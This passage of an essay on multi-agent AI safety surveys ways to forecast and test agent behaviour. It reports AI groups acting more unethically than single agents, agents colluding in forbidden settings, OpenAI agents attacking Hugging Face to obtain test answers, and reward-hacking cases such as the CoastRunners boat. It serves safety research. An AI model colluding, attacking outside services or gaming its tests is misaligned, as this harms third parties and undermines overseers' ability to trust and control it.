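Groups of agents can also behave worse than their members would alone. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often acted more unethically than a single agent using the same model. One possible explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does less because others could act.

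Suppose an agent working alone checks for a fault 90% of the time, while each member of a team of four does so only 30% of the time. If the four decide independently, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so the team is less likely to check than the single agent.

### Tools for forecasting and testing

Ratings and small-scale training runs are the best tools for forecasting average strength, provided that the small runs preserve whatever drives the result. They did so in Hex but not in Oware. A small-batch run of hide-and-seek would have missed ramp defence. Runs with a few agents may be equally misleading about a large population, since stability in the theoretical models depends on the number of players.

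To study worst-case behavior, developers can train an adversary to search for exploitable weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo. If the adversary finds none, that is only weak evidence that none exist, and developers have to repeat the search after each major change to the system.

Developers can use checkpoints saved during training to detect a strategy soon after it appears. Comparing practice problems from successive stages of the Lean experiment would have shown the growing number of "or" statements long before the run ended. Although this doesn't predict the strategy, it gives a developer the chance to stop training early. Someone still has to read the samples or choose a suitable measurement, because the headline score may keep rising.

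Transfer tests measure whether a skill works outside the setting that produced it. The hide-and-seek agents barely transferred their building skills, while OpenAI suspects that its models carried collaboration into settings where it was forbidden. Developers should therefore test for transfer to settings where a skill would be harmful, as well as to those where it would be useful.

Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners can expose conventions and misplaced trust that copies of the agent would share, and so might not reveal. Anthropic gave an agent four informants, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any might be unreliable. As that informant lied more often, Mythos 5 continued to make the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Developers could run similar tests using models from other companies, or agents trained to manipulate, as the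 partners.

Few developers publish tests like these. Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One was Vending-Bench Arena, and the other was a set of basic multi-agent capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

### Arguments about safety

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People use open-ended search because it finds things they would not have thought of, and for the same reason they may struggle to control what it finds. A developer could forbid everything unforeseen, but the search would then have little purpose.

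In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue that a system which keeps generating new behaviour is hard to predict and control, and that keeping it aligned is a continuing task. A safety test before release is less reassuring if the system keeps changing afterwards.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) examines failures that interaction between agents can cause, even if no single agent is open-ended. It divides them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and Anthropic's experiments produced examples of all three. In a passage that Anderson quotes, Hammond and colleagues warn of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

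Anderson adds that groups of agents acting without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members started with, because an agent with a modest goal has less need to recruit others. This is speculative, and in the main incident Anderson discusses, the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face kept to the fairly modest aim of getting the answers to a test.

Training a single agent produces surprises too, so they are not a special defect of multi-agent training. Neither the boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners nor the NetHack agent that succeeded by hallucinating had a learning rival. But a rival can make a flaw worth exploiting even after hundreds of millions of uneventful games, so a quiet period may be less reassuring when several agents are learning.

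Because the trends are smooth, developers can often forecast their agents' average strength and decide in advance what safeguards a given level of ability requires. These forecasts help much less when the danger comes from a particular strategy. The equation for Hex predicts how often an agent will win but not what strategy it will use, which a developer worried about sabotage needs to know.

Nobody has yet measured whether multi-agent training surprises people more often than single-agent training. Researchers could test this by training the same model on the same tasks with equal computation, once alone and once among other learners. Before training, experts would list every behaviour they expected from each run. Judges who did not know which run was which could then count the observed behaviours that were not on the lists.
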